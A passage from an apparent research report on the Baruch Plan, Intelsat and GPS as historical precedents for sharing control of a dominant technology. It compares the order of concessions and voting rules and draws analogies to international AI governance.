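President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the Authority and most of its functions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the consultants had. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties. Baruch's best-known change was to call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of anyone who broke the atomic treaty, with no veto to protect them.

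Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over full information on how to produce atomic energy only after nations had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. The system would take effect in stages, which the Authority's charter would either fix or provide a way to decide. Baruch's proposals of 5 December, which Gromyko relayed to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), let the UN commission decide when each stage was complete.

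Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made his counter-proposal on 19 June. All parties would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organize the exchange of information and see that nations kept the agreement, and the veto would stay. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council could also impose sanctions and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

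The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn, according to the historian David Holloway, who draws on cables from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned in October that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved this on 9 November. The new bodies would still have been part of the Security Council system, and the Soviet Union still wanted the ban on weapons to come first.

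### Who would give up what first?

Nobody wrote a detailed timetable for the American plan, but the consultants and Baruch settled enough of the order of its steps to show what each side would have risked. The table lists those steps in order.

| Stage | What the Soviet Union would have given up by then | What the United States would still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negotiation | Nothing | Everything except some secret theory |
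| 2. The treaty takes effect and the Authority opens | Its veto over punishment, and its claim to build a bomb freely | Its bombs, its plants, its practical know-how and the option to go on making bombs |
| 3. The Authority surveys and takes over uranium and thorium | The secrecy of its deposits, and its own supply of ore | Its bombs, its plants and the bomb material it had already made |
| 4. The Authority takes over existing plants and builds others abroad | Any enrichment plants and plutonium reactors of its own | Its remaining bombs, and plants on its soil that it no longer legally owned |
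| 5. The bombs go, and the Authority learns how to make them | All of the above | Experienced bomb-makers, and the plants within its reach |

At the first stage, the United States would have borne the risk, because it would have had to reveal some secret theory to explain its plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this information could save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. If the Soviet Union had then walked out, it would have kept the information and the United States would have gained nothing.

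If the United States had stopped at the second stage, the Soviet Union would have lost some time, but it could have withdrawn from the treaty and resumed work on a bomb. If the Soviet Union had stopped at that stage, the United States would have lost more scientific secrets, since the new Authority would need most of them, but the United States would still have had every bomb and plant.

The third stage carried the greatest risk for the Soviet Union. If the United States had stopped there, the Soviet Union would already have shown foreign geologists its uranium and interrupted the supply to its own bomb programme. It could have reopened the mines, but it could not have made their locations secret again, and those locations would presumably have interested American war planners. If the Soviet Union had stopped there, the United States would have lost the use of some ore for a while and kept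 its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through with little loss.

The consultants wanted every member to share what it knew about raw materials, so the claim that the United States would not have reciprocated at this point seems a little too strong. But the same duty would have affected members very unequally, since only the United States had already turned uranium into bombs. Putting raw materials first was the consultants' idea, not Baruch's, and they had assured American readers that if the plan broke down at any time during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position". Baruch offered a copy of their report to every member of the commission, including the Soviet delegation.

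During the fourth stage, the risk would have started to shift towards the United States. Baruch estimated that a country starting from scratch might need several years to make a bomb, while a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. If the Soviet Union had stopped cooperating after the Authority built plants there, the United States would have lost much of its lead, though not its bombs. If the United States had stopped cooperating, it could have taken back Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the Soviet Union would have had only whatever plants the Authority had finished on its territory.

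The United States would have given up its remaining bombs only at the last stage. If either side had broken the treaty after that, both would have had plants to seize, but the Americans would probably have built new bombs faster because they had made them before.

The plan therefore depended on how the parties would reach the last stage. The exit condition was that control should be "adequate" and "effective", which left much to the judgment of whoever applied it. Under Baruch's December proposals, that would have been a commission of twelve countries, in which the Soviet Union turned out to have one ally. If the commission could not agree that a stage was complete, the United States would have kept what it still held.

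The United States could also add conditions. An American policy paper of 1947, in the State Department's disarmament files, called for safeguards before every step of any disarmament programme. It also said that no commitment to disarm should take effect until the wartime allies had concluded their peace treaties and the United Nations had the armed forces envisaged in its Charter. The United Nations never received those forces. These conditions were not part of Baruch's offer, but they suggest that Soviet officials had some reason to doubt that the final stage would ever come.

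The Soviet order of steps shifted the risk to the United States. All parties would first have signed a convention against atomic weapons, giving up only their legal freedom to make and use them. Within three months the United States would have had to destroy its bombs, while the Soviet Union had none to destroy. The Soviet Union could then have broken its promise without losing anything. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko's original plan included no inspectors who might have found it. The United States could also have cheated by hiding a few bombs, and a Soviet Union that had honestly stopped its own programme would have had no way to match them.

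The United States might have lost less by giving up its bombs first than most people supposed. Gromyko's plan left factories and uranium in national hands, so the Americans could have kept Oak Ridge, Hanford and their skilled staff. They also had only about thirteen bombs to give up, even in the spring of 1947. In principle, they could have made new bombs faster than the Soviet Union could make its first. But according to an online history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, American leaders relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe while the US army demobilized. They would not give it up in exchange for a promise they could not verify.

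Each government was therefore asking the other to trust a promise it could not enforce. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States to disarm later, when it would still hold all the bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to trust that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb.

Overlapping the stages might have reduced both risks, and a plan that Byrnes had taken to Moscow in December 1945 would have allowed it. The United States might, for example, have stopped making bombs on the day that geologists entered the Soviet Union, and given up some of its stockpile each time they finished a region. But the exchange would still have been unequal. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs as long as it kept its plants, while the Soviet Union had mainly a promise and the secrecy of its resources to offer, and could never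 have recovered the secrecy.

### The vote and the stalemate

On 30 December 1946, the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included Baruch's proposals. According to the commission's first report (United Nations, 1946), the Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft. Gromyko again demanded an early ban on atomic weapons that morning, according to a contemporary news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The adopted report put the ban in the same treaty that would set up the system of control.

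The majority could not put the plan into effect because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. According to OSTI, the plan had effectively failed by then, though token debate continued into 1948. That year the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. The United Nations record shows that the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, said the proposal was meant to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. In November, according to Holloway, the Soviet delegation received instructions to treat production quotas as useless without a ban on weapons, so the dispute over which steps should come first had hardly changed.

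The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much less authority than the agency Baruch had proposed and owned none of the great powers' bomb plants.

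### Four explanations for the failure

Some blame American insincerity. In a 1946 letter to Truman, reproduced by History Matters, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace listed the continued production of bombs, the test explosions at Bikini Atoll, the new long-range bombers and the search for air bases around the world. He warned that to other countries it must look "as if we were only paying lip service to peace". Zaidi and Dafoe go further, concluding that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda.

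The consultants seem to have believed that their plan could work, and Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that they did. Byrnes had come to favor cooperation partly because the bomb was not helping him bargain with the Soviet Union. It is also hard to infer bad faith from the order of the stages, because a government that sincerely wanted international control would have made much the same offer as a cynical one, though with less confidence that the other side would refuse. Even a sincere government would have been reluctant to destroy its bombs before it could check on its rival.

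Another explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. His crash programme began ten months before Baruch's speech and continued throughout the negotiations. Holloway thinks it made sense for Stalin to attack the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative, because Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. He quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later, "I am certain that Stalin would not have given up" building his own bomb.

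Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. That expectation may have been one reason Stalin was so determined, which makes it hard to separate Soviet determination from American insincerity. A diplomat's memory after forty years is also limited evidence, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American. Still, the early start of the Soviet programme is hard to explain as a reaction to Baruch's terms.

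Secrecy and domestic politics also made an agreement harder. The consultants could not publish all the facts behind their reasoning, and the 1946 Atomic Energy Act was about to cut off American exchanges with other countries. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in early 1946, while the consultants were writing. Baruch had personal reasons to change their plan. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he wanted to be more than a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and that he may have wanted to protect private companies and limit the American risk. These pressures help explain the form of the American offer, but they explain less about why Stalin turned it down.

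The fight over the veto may have been unnecessary. Baruch made removing the veto central to his plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe think this probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real penalty would have been the threat of war, and a country willing to fight would not have needed the Security Council's permission.

A fourth view is that the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other too little for any terms to work. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written in September 1945, warned of a secret and "rather desperate" arms race. Henry Stimson argued that whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered much less than whether it was a willing partner by then. Relations were considerably worse by the time Baruch spoke. In early 1946 the Soviet Union had missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from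 Iran, and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech.

But lack of trust cannot fully explain the failure, because staged agreements are designed for parties that do not trust each other. The consultants wanted to balance atomic plants among countries so that each would be protected even if its rivals cheated. Under their plan, though, this balance would have come only after the stages at which the Soviet Union most needed it.

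### Unwilling, or badly ordered?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They cite conflicting interests around the world, very different expectations and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. They also caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the result. These two judgments are somewhat in tension, but both are reasons not to rely too much on the outcome alone.

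Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, give more weight to the Soviet view of the terms in *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025). According to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals should not be expected to see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

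The Soviet Union refused the offer before the United States had to give up a single bomb or plant, so the failure cannot establish that monopolists will not give up control. Nobody knows whether Truman or a later president would have carried out the last stage. The failure may mean only that this offer put the steps in the wrong order. The United States would not disarm first, and it preferred to let a body where it could expect a majority decide the timing.

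The order of the stages seems to have been enough to make the offer fail, because it gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse even if Stalin had been willing to do without a bomb. A better order probably would not have saved the plan, since the evidence from his bomb programme and from Gromyko suggests that he was unwilling. That evidence falls short of proof, because nobody offered him a deal in which the United States would give up its bombs early and under inspection.

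Apart from the order of its stages, the offer was weak because it asked the Soviet Union to stop its own work in return for a later share in atomic energy, when the Soviet Union could expect to have its own bomb before long. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. A rival that expects to break a monopoly by itself has little reason to wait for the holder to share the technology, especially if it must halt its own work in the meantime.

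Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then each superpower could devastate the other, and both had an interest in stopping more countries from getting the bomb. They agreed to restrict a technology they both already had, and neither had to give up its own weapons first.

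## How did Intelsat go from American majority control to private ownership?

In the early 1960s the United States led in another new technology, communications satellites. It offered a share to friendly countries which, unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, had no prospect of catching up soon. They accepted, and the organization they founded in 1964 became the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. An American company managed it and held most of the votes, under "interim" terms that the members agreed to replace.

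Intelsat's members replaced its original terms in 1973, about three years late. The new terms ended the American majority and set an end date for the American company's management. The members took another 28 years to turn Intelsat into a private company. A written clause started the 1973 change, and partners whom the United States needed kept it going. Privatization came mostly from competition, some of which the American government had licensed.

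### An American company for a global system

A communications satellite relays telephone calls and television between distant ground stations. Intelsat owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, while its members owned the ground stations. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. It never had a monopoly on international calls, because undersea cables carried them too.

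In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. American communications satellites were ahead of Soviet ones, so a worldwide network offered a fairly quick victory, along with influence in newly independent countries.

Without government action, AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, would probably have owned the network. The company favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky. Each ground station would have needed at least two expensive tracking antennas, one for the satellite in use and one for the next to rise, and only countries with heavy traffic could have afforded them. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator matches the Earth's rotation and stays at one point in the sky, so one fixed antenna is enough.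 The government preferred this kind because poor countries and soldiers in the field could use it.

AT&T objected that the signal took too long to travel that far and back for a normal conversation. William Gilbert Carter, the State Department official who handled the early talks, says in *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (Seavey, 1985) that the Americans answered this at a 1963 radio conference in Geneva by setting up a link through an experimental satellite and inviting delegates to telephone their ambassadors at the United Nations. He thought this settled the choice, because the heads of national telephone services had heard for themselves that the line was good.

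Congress had by then created a company to build the network, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). An anniversary booklet by COMSAT (1978) dates the company's founding to 1 February 1963. Comsat was privately owned, but the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 required it to work with organizations in other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the public held the rest. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

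In 1964 Comsat raised $200 million from investors, the full estimated cost of the first global network. Carter saw this partly as a bargaining tactic, because it let the Americans tell the British they did not need British money. Some American officials wanted to build the system alone and rent circuits to everyone else.

The United States shared ownership anyway because it wanted credit for cooperation, which it would not have earned by imposing a system. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory, to agree on radio frequencies in a body where each country had one vote, and to supply customers at the other end of each call. Carter said that the system could not have covered its costs without Europe's traffic.

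### A deal that both sides called temporary

European governments considered building a rival system, but they had no rocket that could launch one. They negotiated as a bloc instead. They mainly worried about being permanently locked into American technology, and their industries wanted time to catch up. Carter recalled that the Americans proposed the word "interim" to meet this concern, since it promised the Europeans another chance to negotiate once they were stronger. Carter said the United States conceded this because it needed an agreement quickly, and that Comsat hoped to keep its leading role by doing the job well.

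Forethought describes the bargain as the United States trading later influence for early control. The American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, and they thought the most important decisions, such as the type of satellite, would come first. They expected to have to make promises about what would follow the interim period in exchange for controlling it. They also tried to make that period last as long as possible.

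The promise to renegotiate is in Article IX of the 1964 agreement, which the British government published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system starting operation, and no later than 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the members would try to bring the permanent terms into force by 1 January 1970.

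The clause required the permanent terms, at a minimum, to uphold the aim of a single global system, protect the members' investments, give all parties a chance to contribute to general policy, and admit any country that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. None of this obliged the United States to give up its majority. The committee even had to consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent.

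Delay also favoured the United States, because Article XV kept the interim agreement in force until a permanent one replaced it. If the members missed the 1970 date, Comsat would keep its votes and its job as manager, and nobody would face a penalty.

### Counting the votes

Each founding member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The annex to the 1964 agreement gave Comsat, which represented the United States, 61 per cent. Britain had 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each, and fifteen smaller members shared the other 18.4 per cent.

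When a new country joined, every existing member's quota shrank in proportion. But the newcomers' original quotas could total no more than 17 per cent, which left at least 83 per cent for the founders. New members could therefore reduce the American share, held by Comsat, from 61 per cent to no less than 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83), so Comsat would keep its majority however many countries joined.

The American share was 61.0 per cent according to the annex, whose nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100 with that figure. Forethought gives the share as 60.1 per cent, probably because two digits were swapped. That is inconsistent with the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent it also gives, since 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9, slightly less than a majority.

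| Members | Share in 1964 (%) | Share once newcomers reach the cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, which Comsat could supply alone as long as enough other members turned up. Decisions on fourteen subjects of greater importance, including satellite design, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, which at first came to 73.5 per cent. The other members together held 39 per cent, so they could not decide anything on these subjects without Comsat.

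Comsat needed 12.5 points of support from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan could provide only 8.5, so it also needed some European votes. But after sixty days of deadlock, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of the decisions needed to build the first global network. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had insisted on bringing into the negotiations, could meet that requirement without Europe. If they sided with Comsat, Europe could delay the first satellites by two months but could not stop them.

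New members would have weakened Europe further. If they had reached their cap, they and the three non-European founders would have held 24 per cent of the votes, so Comsat could have found the 12.5 points it needed on any subject without Europe.

The cap on newcomers guaranteed Comsat a majority, which was more than it needed for a veto. Under the 12.5-point rule, Comsat could have blocked important decisions with any share above 43.75 per cent. The majority also let it settle routine business alone, but the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so Comsat seldom had to outvote anyone.

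### Three years late

The members met the first two deadlines in Article IX. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. Leonard Marks, the first head of the American delegation, thought one session would be enough, according to *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). Washburn, who took over the delegation at the end of 1969 and soon chaired the whole conference, said the talks lasted 27 months.

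The American opening position would have changed little at Intelsat. In October 1967, according to the briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, the United States proposed an annual assembly of members "generally of low key importance" and wanted to keep a single system, with Comsat as manager "at least for the present". The other members wanted an international staff to take over management soon, and the Europeans wanted the right to set up their own regional system.

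Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises, and the conference agreed on the final text in May 1971. The new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, three years and six weeks after the target date. By then Comsat had run Intelsat for more than eight years.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61 per cent, with a floor of 50.6 | In line with use, with a ceiling of 40 per cent |
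| Important decisions | Comsat could block them alone | Comsat needed three allies to be sure of blocking them |
| Management | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat until February 1979, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Separate systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Allowed after consultation |
| Assembly of all member countries | None | One vote for each country |

The United Nations Treaty Series published the new terms in *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Votes on the new board of governors depended on how much each member used the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors,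 whatever their votes. With 40 per cent, Comsat could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But the rest of the board, which had about twenty governors, could approve a decision without Comsat unless three other governors joined it in opposition.

Unlike the renegotiation, Comsat's management contract had a firm end date, six years after the agreement came into force. The board had to start a study of permanent management within one year and report within four, and the assembly had to choose a structure within five. A director general would take office before the contract ended. The transfer took place on schedule in 1979. Comsat could still bid for work, because the agreement required the director general to contract out technical functions as far as practicable.

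Members who wanted their own satellites had to consult Intelsat first. For an international system, the assembly would consider whether the system might interfere with Intelsat's satellites or cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", and would make recommendations within six months. Washburn said the delegates argued for a long time over whether to penalize a country that ignored the recommendations, and eventually decided against it.

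They also disagreed about what would count as a finding against a new system. Correspondence published by the US State Department describes two readings of the draft. Under the first, the assembly could object only by a two-thirds vote. Under the second, which the American delegation shared, a proposal that failed to win two-thirds support automatically received a negative finding, so a minority could have withheld Intelsat's approval.

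The assembly's opinion had no legal force, but it mattered to the Europeans because they still depended on American rockets, and an unfavorable opinion could prevent a launch. Since 1965, an American directive had forbidden launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. The US government had now given European ministers preliminary assurances about what it would do if the assembly found against them.

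### Why Washington gave up its majority

The United States could have kept the interim terms. They had no expiry date, and the new agreement needed the approval of members with two-thirds of the quotas, so it could not take effect without Comsat. The United States also had no close rival. The Soviet Union's competing organization, Intersputnik, dates from 1971 and stayed tiny, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

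Washburn's explanation was that Comsat expected to lose its majority anyway, because American use of the satellites would grow more slowly than other countries' use. This can be only part of the reason, because the interim terms guaranteed Comsat a majority regardless of its traffic. But to keep its full quota, Comsat would have had to keep supplying more than half of the network's capital while its share of the traffic fell. It would also have had to defend its position to 79 member countries, up from the 19 listed in the original annex.

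By then, the United States had also achieved what it wanted from early control. Intelsat had adopted the type of satellite that the United States preferred and had covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States therefore had less to lose by giving up votes than it had in 1964.

The other members also had some leverage. European governments controlled their national telephone networks, and any member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice. The American government had promoted Intelsat as a model of peaceful cooperation, so it had strong reason to avoid a walkout. The Europeans were also planning satellites through a body called the European Space Conference. These plans were some years from success, but they made a rival system a more credible threat than it had been in 1964.

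Comsat was less willing to give way than the government was. Washburn thought its chairman, James McCormack, took the outcome as a personal defeat. But Comsat could not dictate American foreign policy, as the government had shown before the interim agreement was signed. In the summer of 1964, Comsat's first chairman, Leo Welch, refused to send anyone to a drafting session in London unless someone from Comsat led the delegation. The company was about to sell its shares to the public, and the State Department had to comment on the offering. Carter and two colleagues wrote in a draft comment that there was no prospect of any international agreement because of Comsat's refusal. They read it to Welch over the telephone, and he gave in.

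Given the choice, Comsat would probably have kept its majority, just as the Army would have kept the atomic programme in 1946.

The renegotiation clause gave the other members a date on which to demand talks and made the interim terms hard to defend as permanent. The members reached new terms although Intelsat had no strong competitor in sight, which is fairly good evidence that the clause had some effect. The dominant member faced no penalty for missing the deadline, which is consistent with the three-year delay.

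The United States' main concession in 1973 was to share control of Intelsat. Intelsat remained the only global system of its kind, and any country could already use it. Other countries could now build their own satellites without breaking the agreement, but few had the money to build them or a way to launch them.

### The end of the single system

Forethought draws mainly on Intelsat's years up to 1973 and only briefly covers the later ones, when Intelsat lost its near-monopoly and its members gave up public ownership.

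Domestic systems came first, with Canada launching a satellite for its own territory in 1972 and the United States following in 1974. That year France and West Germany launched the regional satellite Symphonie on an American rocket. Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979, and the European organization Eutelsat launched its first satellite in 1983. Arab countries and Indonesia also set up regional systems. These systems took some of Intelsat's business, but it kept the busiest intercontinental routes.

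American companies challenged Intelsat on those routes. In March 1983 a small firm called Orion asked for permission to compete across the Atlantic, though it had "no satellites and no known customers", as Cowhey and Aronson wrote in *The Great Satellite Shootout*. Other applicants soon followed. Cowhey and Aronson compared them to the small companies that had used legal loopholes to start breaking up AT&T's monopoly in the United States, before larger firms supplied the money to finish breaking it up.

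The Reagan administration favoured competition in telecommunications generally. In November 1984 Reagan determined that satellite systems to rival Intelsat were in the national interest, and in 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, began to approve them. PanAmSat, one of the successful applicants, launched the first privately owned satellite for international service in 1988.

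The new companies still had to consult Intelsat, but the 1973 terms gave the assembly no power to stop them. The Europeans had wanted room for separate systems and the Americans had resisted, but now American companies were using the consultation procedure to compete with the organization their own government had created. Washburn told Seavey that the United States could legally ignore an unfavourable finding, though it would be "thumbing its nose" at most other countries.

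Carter called the decision to license rivals a grave mistake. He thought the rivals would serve only the busy routes and leave Intelsat with higher costs, so developing countries would pay more. Even if most of the new companies failed, he said, the decision would release every other country from its commitment to a single system, and the United States would no longer control what followed. He was working for Intelsat when he said this, so his forecast warrants some caution.

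The forecast about prices seems to have been wrong. Forethought reports that competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to charge less. Because Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, developing countries also paid less. Carter's forecast of a loss of commitment was more accurate, since richer members saw less reason to keep supporting this arrangement when they could buy service elsewhere.

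At first the FCC did not let the new companies connect to the public telephone network, because the State and Commerce Departments wanted to protect Intelsat. The companies could sell a private network to a bank, for example, but could not carry ordinary calls. Washburn, an FCC commissioner until 1982, doubted that anyone could enforce the rule and compared it to cheesecloth. The government lifted the last of these limits in the 1990s.

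Washburn expected fibre-optic cables to harm Intelsat more than other satellites would, since cables didn't face the limits that those satellites did and could carry television as well as calls. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. During the 1990s cables took over most calls between the large countries they linked, and Intelsat turned to other services and to places the cables didn't reach.

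The United States opened the market to competitors before Intelsat's members privatized any part of the organization. It did so about two decades after the interim agreement, when the Cold War reasons for a single system still applied. Those reasons had largely disappeared by the time the members had to decide what purpose Intelsat still served.

### Congress sets a deadline

By the mid-1990s, Intelsat's members were discussing how to restructure it. Galloway (1996), a political scientist, described it as a cooperative of 139 states that had been a great success but could not stay as it was. He thought private companies could take over some services, while others were too collective to leave to the market.

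Competitors complained instead that Intelsat had an unfair advantage, because the governments and national telephone companies that owned it often decided who could do business in their countries. It also had tax exemptions and legal immunities that a private company did not. In 1998 the members moved five satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies Satellites, which was to compete with Intelsat. In 1999 they agreed in principle to privatize the rest.

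Congress then added a deadline in March 2000 by passing the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act. Congress could not dissolve an organization that more than a hundred other countries had joined by treaty, but it could restrict Intelsat's business in the United States, the largest market. The Act therefore attached a penalty to each of its main demands.

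- Intelsat had to privatize by 1 April 2001, in a way that did not harm competition in the United States. If it failed, the FCC would have to limit or refuse its applications to provide anything beyond core services, which were mainly ordinary telephone calls and occasional television broadcasts.
- The new company had to sell shares to the public by about 1 October 2001, so that the old members would lose their hold on it. The FCC could extend this date to the end of 2002. A company that missed it would face similar limits on its American business.

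Intelsat became a private company on 18 July 2001, three and a half months after the first deadline. The FCC had reviewed the privatization plan by then and did not shut Intelsat out of the market. The members had agreed to privatize before the Act passed, so the Act probably affected the timing and terms more than the decision itself.

The second deadline, for selling shares to the public, slipped much further. Market conditions were poor, and Congress postponed the sale more than once. In 2004 it allowed Intelsat to avoid the sale by certifying that it had met the purpose of the requirement in other ways. Intelsat did not offer shares to the public until 2013. The law set penalties for missing either deadline, but Congress changed the law rather than enforce the second.

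At first, the telephone companies and agencies that had represented Intelsat's members owned most of the new company's shares. The largest shareholder, with roughly a quarter, was the American defence company Lockheed Martin, which had bought Comsat in 2000. A group of private investment firms bought the whole company in 2005. In 2006 Intelsat bought PanAmSat, the most successful of its American challengers. Intelsat went through bankruptcy between 2020 and 2022, and the Luxembourg satellite company SES bought it in 2025.

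By then, governments had given up their ownership and votes, and anyone with a licence and enough money could compete. This was a much fuller release of control than the one in 1973, but it came 37 years after the interim agreement, after competition had greatly reduced the value of exclusive control.

### The duties that remained

The treaty organization continued after the sale as ITSO, which no longer owned satellites. Its job was to ensure that the private company met its public duties to maintain worldwide coverage and connections, give all customers access without discrimination, and keep serving countries that depended heavily on Intelsat.

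The last of these is the "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation" in the amended treaty, which the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs (2009) published. It was mainly for poor countries and those with few telephone lines. The company promised them continued service and protection against price rises under contracts that ran for twelve years from privatization, until 2013.

ITSO's power came from a contract with the company, the Public Services Agreement. The company took over the valuable orbital positions and radio frequencies that the members had held in common, and now held them under American and British licences. ITSO could complain if the company neglected its duties, but it could not take the satellites back or run a service itself.

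This weakness became a practical concern after the 2005 sale, when the company took on heavy debts. ITSO feared that in a bankruptcy someone might acquire the satellites and licences without the public duties that its treaty was supposed to guarantee, so it asked the FCC, the American regulator, to intervene. In 2008 the FCC changed Intelsat's licences to require the company to remain a party to the Public Services Agreement and to prevent anyone from succeeding to its rights under the treaty without accepting the same duties.

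## What did the United States give up when it opened GPS to civilians?

Intelsat gave its members votes, but the Global Positioning System (GPS) does not give its billions of users a vote on how it is run. The American military began developing GPS in 1973 and still operates it, and anyone may use its public signals for free. For most of the 1990s, the military deliberately made the public signal less accurate. When President Bill Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, civilians gained much better access to GPS but no control over it. The European Union built its own system even though its members could use GPS for free.

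### One set of satellites, two services

At least 24 GPS satellites circle the Earth about every twelve hours, and each broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock, but a clock error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. This error is the same for every satellite, so it adds only one unknown. Four satellites give the receiver four equations, which it solves for latitude, longitude, height and the error in its own clock.

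A GPS receiver measures how long a satellite's signal takes to arrive by generating a copy of the satellite's code, a long string of ones and zeros, and shifting the copy until it matches the incoming signal. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace et al., 1995), a RAND study, describes the two codes of the original design. The public code has 1,023 digits and repeats every thousandth of a second, so a receiver can find it quickly. The military code runs ten times as fast and lasts a week before repeating, which makes it more accurate and harder to jam or fake. Since January 1994 the United States has encrypted the military code, so that only receivers with the right chips can use it. One operator can therefore run a precise service and a coarser one from the same satellites.

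GPS receivers don't send anything back to the satellites, so the operator cannot tell who is using the public signal. It therefore cannot charge or cut off individual users, as a company that sells access to an AI model can. It can still degrade the signal for everyone or jam it in a particular area.

### The airliner story

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 after the airliner strayed into Soviet airspace. All 269 people on board died. Two weeks later, the White House's *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack* (1983) offered GPS to civilian aircraft once the system became operational, which was then expected in 1988. This statement is the source of the story, often repeated in popular histories, that President Ronald Reagan responded to the attack by opening a purely military system to civilians.

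Civilian use was part of the plan from the beginning. In the April 1973 order that set up the programme, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements told the designers to consider civil users' needs, as quoted in The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*. The programme's 1974 management plan described the public code as a signal for "both the military and civil user". In April 1981 the Defense Department announced in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it would give civilians worldwide the best accuracy that national security allowed, which it expected to be about 200 metres (McLaughlin 1997, *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*). Companies were selling non-military receivers at least a year before the airliner was lost, according to GPS Declassified's *Richard Debunks GPS Myth on History Rage Podcast*.

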